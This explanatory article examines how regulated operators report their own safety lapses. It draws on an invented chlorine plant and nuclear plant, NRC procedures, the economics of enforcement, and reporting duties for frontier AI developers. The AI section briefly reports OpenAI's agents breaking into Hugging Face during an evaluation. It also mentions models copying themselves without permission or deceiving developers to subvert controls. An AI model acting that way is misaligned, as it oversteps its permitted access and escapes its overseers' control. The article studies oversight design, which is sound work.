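# Self-reporting of safety lapses by regulated operators, from hazardous industries to AI developers

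## What does it mean for an operator to report its own safety lapses?

In safety regulation, self-reporting means that an operator, the company running a hazardous activity, tells the authorities about its own accidents, failures and rule breaches. The operator may be an airline, a nuclear utility, a drug maker or a chemical manufacturer. Some reports are required by law, and others are voluntary. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical US industries, from nuclear power to dams, and found that eight had reporting systems other than databases kept by independent groups. Laws in California and the European Union now impose comparable reporting duties on companies that develop advanced AI.

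### A skipped test and five possible reporters

In an invented case, a plant keeps liquefied chlorine in a pressurised tank. A relief valve should open if the pressure climbs too high, and the plant is scheduled to test the valve every twelve months. In March the plant is behind on its orders and the test would stop production for a day, so a supervisor postpones it, and nobody sets a new date. Nothing has leaked, and the valve may be in perfect order or may have rusted shut.

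In the United States, a plant like this would normally fall under a rule of the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The rule is meant to prevent catastrophic releases of dangerous chemicals or minimise their consequences, according to *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* in eCFR, the government's online regulations. The Environmental Protection Agency has a parallel rule, which requires the owner to test process equipment at intervals consistent with manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice, and to document each test, according to the copy provided by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. The plant has therefore very probably broken a rule, although it has hurt nobody.

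The company could report this itself. It has the schedule, the maintenance log and the valve's history, and it can settle the most important question by testing the valve tomorrow. It also has the most to lose, since it could face a fine, a lawsuit, a forced shutdown and a bad reputation in the town. But the company's managers know only what their staff tell them, and the supervisor has little reason to tell them about this.

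The technician who should have done the test knows that it didn't happen and who gave the order. She may not know whether an engineer approved the delay. If she reports it, she risks her job and may incriminate herself. Wei and Heim found in the literature that fear of being identified and facing reprisals is a main reason individuals keep quiet, even in systems that promise anonymity.

A neighbour of a plant risks almost nothing by calling the regulator, but he knows of very few lapses to report. A missed valve test makes no noise or smell, so he would learn of it only when the valve failed, which the test is meant to prevent.

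A hired auditor might also find the gap in the log, provided that she looks at this valve and that nobody has filled in the missing entry. But this could happen long after March, since Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Uncover Mechanical Integrity Issues* (2022) notes that plants under these rules must conduct a compliance audit every three years. The auditor is also paid by her client, and a harsh report may lose her the next contract. A government inspector has no client to please and can demand records and question staff. OSHA has an agency-wide instruction on employers' compliance with the process safety rule. But the inspector sees the plant only on the days he visits, and he has to know which of several thousand records to ask for.

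### Accidents, near misses and procedural failures

The missed test is a *procedural failure*, a breach of a required safety step, whether or not harm follows. Suppose in June the pressure spikes, the valve sticks, and a worker happens to notice and shuts off the feed in time. That is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If nobody notices and the tank bursts, the plant has had an *accident*.

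Wei and Heim divide the stages leading to harm more finely. A hazard is a condition that enables a system to cause harm, such as a valve that has rusted shut. A situation is a hazard in a setting where it could cause harm, such as the same valve on a full tank. Next come the near miss and the harm event, the only two stages that count as incidents in their scheme. The skipped test doesn't fit comfortably into any of the four. It leaves the operator not knowing whether a hazard exists, which is why a system built around incidents so easily overlooks procedural failures. People can notice an incident from the harm it causes or nearly causes, but they have to look for a hazard that has not yet led to anything, and that was the purpose of the test.

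The terms vary by field. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, counts "pilot deviations" as incidents, so its incidents include some breaches of procedure as well as near collisions. In chemical safety, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as a near miss if a planned control measure or chance interrupted it. The same kind of report therefore covers an event stopped by a worker who happened to notice a gauge and one stopped by a safety system, although only the second shows that the plant's controls worked.

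Near misses matter because there are many more of them than accidents, which gives an operator more to learn from. A hospital study cited by Wei and Heim found that 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. These ratios come from medicine and shouldn't be applied to chlorine tanks, but near misses plausibly outnumber accidents in other industries too.

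### Three kinds of report

Reports differ in who makes them and whether the law requires them. In a *required event report*, the operator tells the regulator, within a set time, about a type of event listed in law. Medical device manufacturers report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration this way. In US nuclear power, such a report can start a long exchange that ends with a checked repair. In a *voluntary disclosure*, the operator admits a violation that it had no duty to report. The FAA has a programme for companies that do this. A *confidential report* comes from an individual, such as a pilot or technician, and goes to a body that keeps the person's name from the employer and often from the regulator too.

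In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Dixon and Frase (2024) distinguish mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. These categories help identify whom a reporting system leaves out, but they are less useful for understanding why anyone would report, since the voluntary category includes both a company that confesses a violation and a technician who reports one without the company's knowledge.

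They argue that a regulator needs all three, and their most striking evidence comes from New York hospitals. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by a hospital accreditation body collected 176 from the same state. The ratio of about 63 to one overstates the effect of making reporting mandatory. The voluntary system covered "sentinel events", those that end in death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and the mandatory one may well have covered more. Even with a generous allowance for that difference, the gap suggests that hospitals left out a great deal when they had the choice.

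### The choices behind a reporting system

Wei and Heim sort the decisions required to set up a reporting system into seven dimensions. The last column shows how each applies to the chlorine plant.

| Dimension | Options | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Warn other plants, or penalise this one |
| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | The company to OSHA, or the technician to a body that cannot fine anyone |
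| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety |
| Level of risk | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Unclear until somebody tests the valve |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Whether silence is itself an offence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Whether the plant manager learns the technician's name |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | A bulletin to the industry, a visit, a fine |

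The deadline should be added to the seven. Deadlines can differ widely even within one field. For US cybersecurity rules, Dixon and Frase list one hour for federal civilian agencies, 36 hours for banks, and 72 hours for operators of critical infrastructure, or 24 if they have paid a ransom. When the deadline starts to run matters as much as its length. At the plant, it could run from the day in March when the test fell due or from the day a manager discovers the gap. Counting from discovery gives a careless operator more time than an attentive one. A short deadline also produces reports with little detail. Wei and Heim suggest a phased duty for serious AI incidents, in which a quick first notice lets the authorities respond and later amendments explain the causes.

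The reporting threshold, the rule that decides which events count, gives operators the most leeway. If it is too low, the regulator receives too many trivial reports, and companies interpret a vague threshold in their own favour. When US car makers had to hand over documents on safety defects under unclear requirements, some denied that the defects existed or were related to safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the disputed problem. Precise wording can fail too. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study which found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap.

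Whether an operator must report a procedural failure, such as a skipped test, depends almost entirely on the reporting threshold. A rule that covers only injuries or leaks excludes a skipped test that caused neither, while a rule that covers every breach of procedure includes the skipped test but also every late signature.

### The best witness has the most to lose

The central difficulty is that the party with the best information about a lapse is usually the one a report would hurt most. Each of the other four reporters at the plant knows less than the company could learn by asking its own staff.

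Even outsiders who notice a problem tend to report it to the company. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. So an operator often holds other people's reports as well as its own, and decides what happens to them.

The advantage has limits, because an honest operator can still miss things. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

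Fear of liability discourages both individuals and companies from reporting. They commonly name it, together with legal uncertainty, among their top reasons for not reporting. Some firms also keep fewer records so that nobody can use them in court. This seems to me worse than not reporting, because it leaves auditors and inspectors without evidence they would need later. Legal protection might help. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports. But they were only stating an intention, and a company weighing a large penalty may behave differently from an individual doctor.

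### Learning and enforcement pull apart

A regulator may want a report in order to *learn* from it, so that this plant and others can prevent the next failure. It may also want to *enforce* the rules, which means holding the operator responsible through penalties or orders, and deterring others. Both aims are legitimate and need the same facts, but each use of a report changes what people will put in the next one. If the technician's account of the missed test leads to a fine for the plant and a reprimand for her, the regulator has enforced the rule in that case, but other technicians in the district will learn not to report what they know.

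Wei and Heim conclude that few reporting systems serve both learning and enforcement in practice, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Learning works better with voluntary reports, protected names and a recipient that has no power to punish, while enforcement works better with compulsory reports, known names and a recipient that can act on them. They propose building separate systems side by side.

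To get candid accounts from pilots and controllers, the FAA had NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Protection from punishment is apparently not enough to make companies take part if they see no benefit.

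Giving up enforcement also has drawbacks. An anonymous report may be impossible to follow up, and a regulator that never penalises anyone gives careless operators no reason to change. There is some evidence that compulsory disclosure works as a deterrent. The same 2023 study found that duties to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. A regulator that wants this effect has to accept that some operators will try to avoid reporting incidents by classifying them as something else.

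Compromise is easiest for near misses, since nobody was harmed and there is less to punish. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory "good faith" credits for AI firms that disclose them. India has moved in this direction for incidents generally. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), its national guidelines attach no threat of penalty to reports made to an AI incident database, and a separate framework for finance recommends tolerance toward firms that report in good faith. Procedural failures, such as a plant skipping a test, are harder to forgive in advance because the breach is the entire event, and immunity for reporting it would leave nothing to enforce.

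### The same lapse at an AI developer

An AI company can also skip a safety test. The relevant companies are *frontier developers*, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law defines the group differently. Their equivalent of the plant's test schedule is the *safety framework*, a published document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models.

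An AI model goes through several stages that matter for reporting. During *training*, a long computation shapes the model using data and practice on tasks. During *evaluation*, the developer or an outside tester examines what the model can do, including anything dangerous. During *internal use*, the developer's staff use the model for work such as writing code, while the public has no access. *Public release* makes it available to customers. The stages overlap, and a company may rely on a model internally well before anyone outside has heard of it.

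Wei and Heim argue that an AI model can cause harm before release, during training or testing, and that some risks, such as a model copying itself without permission, could arise as soon as the model exists. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Before release there are no customers to complain, so the developer and its staff may be the only people who know that anything went wrong.

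Current reporting rules focus on visible harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is slightly broader and includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no instrument in its collection that imposes a binding duty to report a near miss.

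Suppose a developer commits in its framework to evaluating each new model for dangerous capabilities before staff start using it, and a team in a hurry skips the evaluation. The model may be harmless, but nobody has checked. An engineer knows that the evaluation was skipped, which a customer could not know. A missed evaluation is not, by itself, any of the four kinds of event in California's definition.

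## How does a hazardous industry take a lapse from discovery to a verified fix?

When a US nuclear plant misses a safety test, federal rules prescribe most of what happens next. The operator records the lapse and decides whether it must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants and stations inspectors at them. The operator may also have to write a public report, and must respond if the NRC formally finds a violation.

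A nuclear plant's operating licence includes *technical specifications*, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs, how often staff must test it, and how long it may stay out of order before the plant has to shut down. A plant can therefore break the terms of its licence if staff forget a required test.

A hypothetical plant has several backup pumps to supply cooling water if the normal supply fails. Staff must test each pump every 92 days, and one test is due on 1 March. Technical specifications typically allow a grace period of a quarter of the interval, here 23 days, so the plant has until 24 March. On 10 April an engineer checking the schedule notices that nobody has run the test.

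### The plant's own record

The engineer first makes an entry in the plant's *corrective action programme*, an internal system for recording problems and tracking their repair. Its legal basis is Criterion XVI of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, which requires the operator to promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality". The phrase covers failures, deficiencies and deviations of every size. If a condition is significant, the operator must also find its cause, act to stop it from recurring, and report all this to the appropriate managers.

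Plants interpret the duty broadly, and staff at one plant may write several thousand entries a year, on anything from a broken pump to a wrong date on a form. A senior operator on shift judges whether the affected equipment can still do its job, and staff check whether they must report the problem to the NRC. Managers then rank the entry, give it an owner and set a date for the work. Staff just fix trivial problems, but they investigate the root cause of serious ones.

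This arrangement makes a reporting threshold easier to set, because nuclear power in effect uses two, a very low one for internal entries and a much higher one for formal reports. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at the site full time, can read the internal entries. The regulator can therefore find a procedural failure too small for a formal report, provided that somebody at the plant wrote it down.

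### Telephone calls within hours

Operators must report some events without waiting for an investigation. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, as of July 2026, sets deadlines of one, four and eight hours for calls to the NRC's operations centre. The written report has a separate 60-day deadline.

| Time allowed | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency, or operators deliberately depart from the technical specifications under a rule that permits this in an emergency |
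| Four hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its technical specifications require; the protection system trips a running reactor; the operator plans a news release about a safety matter |
| Eight hours | A main safety barrier is in a seriously degraded condition; a fault could have kept a safety system from doing its job; a contaminated person needs transport to an outside medical facility |
| 60 days, in writing | Most of the technical events above, plus operation in a condition that the technical specifications prohibit |

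The news release is listed alongside technical failures because the calls serve two purposes, according to NRC training material. The agency may have to act at once to protect the public, or it may need accurate information quickly because the public is already worried. A minor leak that will be on the evening news can therefore require a faster call than a more serious fault that nobody outside the plant has noticed.

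The first call may contain very little information. While the event lasts, the operator must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. The last duty is sensible because an operator that could wait for a diagnosis would have an excuse to stay silent when the regulator most needed to know.

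The deadlines for calls run from the "occurrence" of an event. But the rule also covers events up to three years old when the operator discovers them, and calls about those would always be late if the deadline were counted literally from the occurrence. In practice, the count has to start when somebody recognises the event. Deadlines for written reports avoid this problem because they run from discovery.

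At the invented plant, nobody needs to telephone on 10 April, because a missed test is not on the list. Even a broken pump usually would not qualify if another pump in the same system was available and could have done the job.

### The written report within 60 days

The written document is a *Licensee Event Report* ("licensee" is the NRC's word for an operator). eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires one for any operation or condition that the plant's technical specifications prohibited, with certain exceptions, even if nobody was harmed and nothing leaked. For example, the plant must report a safety pump that was out of order for longer than the specifications allow, even if the reactor ran normally and never needed the pump.

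There are three exceptions. The operator does not have to report a breach of a purely administrative specification. It also does not have to report a condition that was no longer prohibited when it discovered the event, because the specification had changed. Finally, it does not have to report an event that consisted solely of a late test, if it corrected the oversight, carried out the test and found that the equipment could perform its safety function.

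Whether a missed test is reportable depends on the result of the late test. Once the engineer discovers the missed test on 10 April, the technical specifications typically give the plant at least 24 hours, and up to one full test interval, to run it before the plant must treat the pump as out of order. If staff run the test on 11 April and the pump works, the plant does not have to send the NRC a written report, and the lapse stays in the corrective action programme.

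Suppose instead that the pump seizes. Staff take it apart and find that a mechanic fitted a bearing wrongly during maintenance on 10 January. The pump has been unable to work for 91 days, and the technical specifications allow, say, 72 hours. The plant has therefore operated in a prohibited condition and must send its report by 10 June, 60 days after it discovered the failure.

The case is harder if nobody can tell when the bearing failed. Under the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73*, which interprets both reporting rules, a plant generally assumes that a fault found in a test arose at the time of the test, unless firm evidence points to an earlier date. Without such an assumption, every failed test would lead to a dispute about the preceding months. But the operator gathers the evidence, so a shallow investigation can miss an earlier failure and leave a reportable event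 unreported, even if nobody lies.

The exception for late tests also has a drawback, because it can hide a badly run schedule. An operator that misses ten tests doesn't have to file a single event report if all ten pumps turn out to be sound, so the NRC would have to notice the pattern in the plant's internal records. The agency accepted this kind of trade-off when it last overhauled the reporting rules. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) was meant to reduce the burden of reporting events with little or no safety significance, while keeping reports of events that the agency might need to act on.

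### What the report must contain

A Licensee Event Report has to make sense to a reader who knows nuclear plants in general but not this one. For the failed pump, it would cover:

- the state of the plant before the event, and any equipment already out of order that contributed to it
- the dates and approximate times, including 10 January, 1 March and 11 April
- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known, and how staff discovered it
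- the maker and model number of the failed component
- the safety consequences, including which other pumps could have done the same job
- the corrective actions planned, including those that make a repeat less likely
- any earlier similar events at the plant that the operator knows of
- the name and telephone number of someone who can answer questions

This plant has two separate errors to explain. A mechanic fitted a bearing wrongly in January, and a planner later lost track of a test that would have exposed the mistake. A good report would address both, since replacing the bearing doesn't fix the scheduling problem. The plant must also mention similar earlier events. If it lost track of another test two years before and promised to repair its scheduling system, a reader can see from the report that the repair failed.

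Because the report must state the cause only "if known," the operator can meet the 60-day deadline before it has finished investigating and add the cause in a later supplement. The NRC can also demand more information in writing when an event is unusually complex or significant.

Under the rule, the operator must describe the corrective actions it plans but doesn't have to say when it will finish them. A plant can file a complete report that promises a new scheduling system and gives no date.

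The reports are public, so other plants can look for the same mistake. Wei and Heim note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear body, has also set up separate international incident reporting systems for power plants, fuel cycle facilities and research reactors.

### How the NRC grades a lapse

Inspectors judge for themselves whether the operator broke a rule, and how badly. They read the report, question staff and examine the maintenance records. They may also find a lapse that the operator never reported.

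The NRC colour-codes most inspection findings at power reactors by safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red. Where it can quantify the risk, it estimates how much the lapse raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase below one in a million is green, one in a million to one in 100,000 is white, one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

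The arithmetic is simple if the risk figures are available. Suppose that the invented plant normally has a yearly core damage risk of 1 in 100,000, and that losing the pump raises it to 3 in 100,000 for as long as the pump is out. The pump was out for 91 days, so the added risk is

(0.00003 − 0.00001) × 91/365 ≈ 0.000005

or about five in a million, which makes the finding white. If the plant had found the bad bearing after ten days, the same sum would give roughly 0.5 in a million, and the finding would be green. Time is a large part of the grade, and a missed test costs time.

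The estimate depends on the accuracy of the plant's risk model, and some lapses don't fit into such a model. A lie to an inspector, for example, may add nothing measurable to the chance of core damage. The NRC therefore still uses an older scale for deliberate violations, violations with actual safety consequences, and violations that hamper its oversight, such as failing to send a required report. The scale has four severity levels, and Level I is the worst. An operator that hides a green lapse can face a separate violation for hiding it.

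### Violations that need no reply

Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy, as it stood before the agency began rewriting its rules in 2025, most violations graded at the bottom of either scale became *non-cited violations*. The inspectors describe and number such a violation in their public report, but the NRC sends no formal notice and imposes no fine. The operator does not have to reply in writing, although it can dispute the finding.

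To qualify, a reactor operator has to enter the violation in its corrective action programme and return to compliance within a reasonable time. The violation must not be wilful. For violations on the older severity scale, the NRC also considers whether they are repeats that earlier corrective action should have prevented.

A reactor operator with an adequate corrective action programme can get this treatment even when the NRC's own inspector found the problem. This saves both sides the time of exchanging formal letters over every minor lapse. It also means that the regulator relies on the operator's internal system to fix most of what goes wrong.

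### The notice of violation and the reply

For a more serious lapse, such as the white finding on the pump, the NRC normally issues a *notice of violation*, a formal statement that the operator broke a stated requirement. Under section 2.201 of the agency's regulations, the notice describes the alleged violation and sets a deadline for a written reply. The default is 20 days, but notices commonly allow 30.

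The reply must state the corrective steps already taken and their results, the steps still to come, and the date of full compliance. The NRC can also require the operator to admit or deny the violation and, if the operator admits it, to explain why it happened. The invented plant might reply as follows.

| Item | The plant's reply |
|---|---|
| Reason | A planner moved the test schedule to new software and left out one pump. A mechanic had fitted a bearing from memory instead of following the procedure |
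| Steps taken | Staff replaced the bearing, and the pump passed its test on 13 April. They compared the new schedule with the old one and found no other gaps |
| Steps planned | A second person will check every change to the schedule. Mechanics will retrain on the bearing procedure by 30 September |
| Date of full compliance | 13 April |

The last two rows show the difference between full compliance and completed corrective action. The plant complied with its licence again once the pump passed its test, but the work that should prevent a repeat continues until September. A regulator that tracked only the compliance date would stop checking before that work was finished.

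A thorough event report can shorten the exchange. Section 2.201 requires a reply only if the NRC believes the operator has not already dealt with the issues, so the agency may accept what the plant wrote in June. If the operator does not send an adequate reply, the NRC can demand to know why it should not modify, suspend or revoke the licence.

### Credit for finding the problem first

A white finding leads to extra inspection, which costs the plant money and takes up its attention. The NRC does not normally fine an operator for a finding graded by colour. Civil penalties mostly apply to violations on the older severity scale, where the NRC's Enforcement Policy lets it reward an operator for finding and correcting its own mistakes.

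The simplest case is a Level III violation that was not wilful, at an operator with no recent record of serious enforcement. The NRC considers only whether the corrective action was prompt and comprehensive. If so, it normally imposes no fine. Otherwise, the operator pays a base fine that depends on licence type and severity level.

For graver, wilful or repeated violations, the NRC also asks whether the operator deserves credit for identifying the problem. The normal result fits into one line:

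penalty = base amount × (2 − number of credits)

An operator earns one credit for finding the problem itself and another for correcting it well. With both credits it pays no fine, with one it pays the base amount, and with neither it pays double. The agency can depart from this formula, and in very serious cases it can fine an operator that has both credits.

An operator most easily earns credit for identification when its staff find a fault by looking for it, before an inspector or a breakdown exposes it. At the invented plant, the engineer's check of the schedule would count in the operator's favour. If the pump had seized during a real emergency, the operator would have earned less credit because the failure itself would have revealed most of the problem. The scheme therefore gives operators a financial reason to look for faults, but only if they think someone else might find them.

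### Who checks that the repair worked?

The operator closes most entries in its corrective action programme on its own authority. NRC inspectors read new entries, follow a sample of problems through to the repair, and periodically examine whether the programme as a whole finds and corrects faults. They also review each Licensee Event Report and record its closure in an inspection report.

A white finding gets closer attention. Inspectors return to judge whether the operator understood the cause and whether its corrective actions address it. At the invented plant, they might ask for the software records, watch a planner change the schedule, and check whether several other pumps were tested on time. A test certificate for the repaired pump would not be enough, because the scheduling problem also had to be fixed.

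"Verified" can therefore mean different things. For a notice of violation, it usually means that a government inspector has examined the repair. For a non-cited violation, it may mean only that the operator marked the work as complete and that an inspector could have checked it. The 2002 discovery of severe corrosion in the reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse in Ohio showed that a plant's condition could be far worse than its operator's assurances suggested.

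Sampling works only if inspectors have enough time, and the NRC's staff want to spend less time on inspections. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, a 2026 staff paper recommended changes that, together with others approved the year before, would cut annualised inspection hours by about 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245. The affected procedures include some for problem identification and resolution, the part of the programme that examines corrective action. The staff argue that they can concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. This may well be right for equipment with a long record of reliability, but an inspector who takes fewer samples is less likely to catch an operator that closes entries too easily.

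### Rules under revision

The reporting rules may change soon. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. By March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a dozen completed or planned rulemakings that affect Part 50, which contains the event-reporting rules and Appendix B. In September the agency proposed to update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, clarify the reporting of defects and noncompliance, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The public has up to 30 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The deadlines of one, four and eight hours and 60 days still apply until a final rule takes effect.

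The industry has wanted lighter rules for years. In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish all non-emergency telephone notifications. The agency's staff later drafted a narrower change that would have dropped calls about events that are unimportant to safety, need no prompt action from the NRC, or can be tracked by the agency in other ways.

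There is a reasonable case for this. A resident inspector often learns of an event on site before the operations centre has logged the call, and calling distracts operators from dealing with the fault. But the case depends on the other ways of tracking events staying in place. If the NRC reduces both calls and inspection hours, inspectors will be less able to catch events that are no longer phoned in, and there will be fewer calls to make up for the reduced inspection.

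A final rule also changes hearing procedures for contested proceedings noticed on or after 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. It sets faster tracks for licensing disputes but not for enforcement cases.

### How other regulators set the deadline and check the fix

Other regulators also use a formal finding, a response and a check, but they divide the work differently. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give a company a list of *inspection observations* at the end of a visit, and the agency may later send a *warning letter* if it considers the violations significant. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, issues *citations* with a date for *abatement*, or removing the hazard. In Britain, an inspector from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) can serve an *improvement notice* under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974.

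| Document | Trigger | Time to reply | Corrective deadline | Right of appeal | Who verifies the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC notice of violation | The NRC concludes that the operator broke a requirement | 20 days, or the time in the notice | The operator states a date | It can deny the violation in its reply, and can request a hearing on a fine | NRC inspectors |
| FDA inspection observations | Inspectors see conditions that may break the law | No duty to reply, but the FDA considers replies within 15 business days before deciding on a warning letter | The company proposes one | None, though it can dispute the observations | The FDA, usually at a later inspection |
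| FDA warning letter | The FDA finds significant violations | 15 working days | The company proposes one and explains any delay | No formal appeal, as the FDA treats the letter as advisory | The FDA, before it sends a close-out letter |
| OSHA citation | An inspection finds a violation | 15 working days to contest | OSHA sets a date for each violation that still needs correcting | An independent review commission | The employer certifies the fix, and OSHA may inspect again |
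| HSE improvement notice | An inspector believes that someone is breaking the law, or has broken it and is likely to do so again | No written reply required | The inspector sets a date, at least 21 days ahead | An employment tribunal, within 21 days | HSE |

Regulators differ most clearly in who sets the deadline for a fix. OSHA and HSE impose a date, while the NRC and the FDA mostly ask the operator to propose one. An imposed date suits a missing guard rail, because an inspector can judge how long it takes to install one. A drug maker with contaminated equipment may have to redesign a production line, and the company knows better than the inspector how long that will take. But the company also has an interest in exaggerating the time it needs, so the FDA expects reasons for a delay.

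OSHA relies most on the operator's word. An employer generally has to certify within ten calendar days of the abatement date that it has removed the hazard. For more serious violations, it must add evidence, such as photographs or receipts. The employer also has to tell the affected workers, who are well placed to notice if the certificate is false. If the skipped valve test at the chlorine plant led to a citation, the plant could test the valve, send in the paperwork and perhaps never have a follow-up inspection.

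After issuing a warning letter, the FDA does not send a close-out letter until it has verified that the company made the corrections it promised. Warning letters are public and customers read them, so the company has a reason to finish the work. But a company that has fixed everything may still have to wait for an inspector to return.

Appeals can delay a repair. An employer that contests an OSHA citation in good faith does not have to fix the hazard until the case ends, and an appeal against a British improvement notice also suspends the notice. At the chlorine plant, a dispute over the rule could leave the valve untested for months while the tank stays full. If British inspectors see a risk of serious personal injury, they can instead serve a prohibition notice, which stops the activity and stays in force during an appeal unless the tribunal decides otherwise.

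## Why would an operator report itself?

An operator that reports a hidden violation accepts a certain fine in place of one it might never have to pay. Few would do this unless the certain fine were smaller, so regulators often offer a discount, such as the NRC's credit for operators that identify their own violations. Friehe (2006) notes in *Fairness and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* that authorities frequently punish offenders less if they report themselves. A regulator can set the discount so that a violation costs the operator almost as much as it did before the discount was offered, even though the discount can look like a reward for breaking the rules.

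### The price of a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to an economic model in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Suppose a regulator catches one hidden violation in five and fines the operator $100,000 for each one it catches. An operator that stays silent pays, on average, the fine times the probability of being caught, which is $20,000 per violation. If the regulator lowers the fine to $19,000 for any operator that confesses before an investigation begins, confessing saves $1,000 on average, so the operator confesses.

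The discount for self-reporting hardly affects the earlier decision to break the rule. An operator tempted to skip a safety test compares the cost of the test with the fine it expects. With or without the discount, it would skip a test costing $25,000 and run one costing $15,000. The discount changes the decision only if the test costs between $19,000 and $20,000, and the regulator can narrow that range by setting the fine for self-reporting at $19,999.

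The regulator gains a good deal from the discount. Without it, the regulator has 100 hidden violations to investigate, solves 20 and collects $2 million. With it, all 100 operators come forward and pay a total of $1.9 million, and the regulator has nothing to investigate. A second benefit, according to Kaplow and Shavell, is that operators that report themselves face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. This matters to a small firm that could survive a bill for $19,000 but not one for $100,000.

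Self-reporting saves a regulator the most work when investigations start from a visible event. If dead fish turn up in a river, the regulator doesn't have to search for the culprit if the factory upstream reports itself. Skipped tests leave no visible sign, so inspectors have to look for them. They must keep looking even when every operator seems to be reporting, because operators report only for fear of the inspectors and would soon stop if the regulator dismissed them.

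Later work found a further cost and a further benefit of self-reporting. Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, included the cost of administering penalties as well as audits. Self-reporting lets a regulator audit less often, but processing many more penalties can use up part of the saving. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, considered clean-up. A company hiding a leaking tank may leave it leaking, since digging it up would attract attention. If the regulator catches one such company in five, the other four tanks go on leaking, whereas a company that has confessed can start digging at once. This is probably the best argument for self-reporting in safety regulation, because a fault repaired early may never hurt anybody.

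The right discount is hard to set because it depends on *p*, which regulators rarely know and which varies between operators. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, modelled offenders who learn more about their own chance of being caught after the offence, then decide whether to confess. Suppose half learn that their chance is 30% and half that it is 10%. With a fine of $100,000 and an offer of $20,000, the first group confesses and pays $20,000, while the second stays silent and expects to pay $10,000. The offer lowers the average expected cost of a violation from $20,000 to $15,000, which weakens deterrence. They show that if these chances are spread evenly over a range, the best discount gets smaller as the range gets wider.

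### Costs beyond the fine

The basic model counts only fines, but a company deciding whether to confess also thinks about its customers, its insurers and the newspapers. An operator that weighs all of this will report if

*r* + *D* < *p*(*s* + *H*)

Here *r* is the fine after reporting and *D* covers the other costs of disclosure, such as lawsuits, lost contracts and staff time. On the right, *s* is the fine if the regulator catches the operator, and *H* covers the other costs of being found out. *H* is usually larger than *D*, because the public now knows about both the lapse and the cover-up. Dividing by *s* + *H* gives the detection probability above which reporting pays:

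*p** = (*r* + *D*) / (*s* + *H*)

This example is invented, apart from the maximum fine. SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so *s* is $1 million. A developer has broken the law once, and nobody outside the company knows. Its lawyers think the state would settle for $200,000 if the company reported itself. They put the other costs of disclosure at $20 million, mostly because a large customer would postpone a contract. If the violation came out some other way, they expect the company to lose $79 million in business and lawsuits, on top of the fine. Reporting then pays if the chance of discovery is above 20.2/80, or about 25%.

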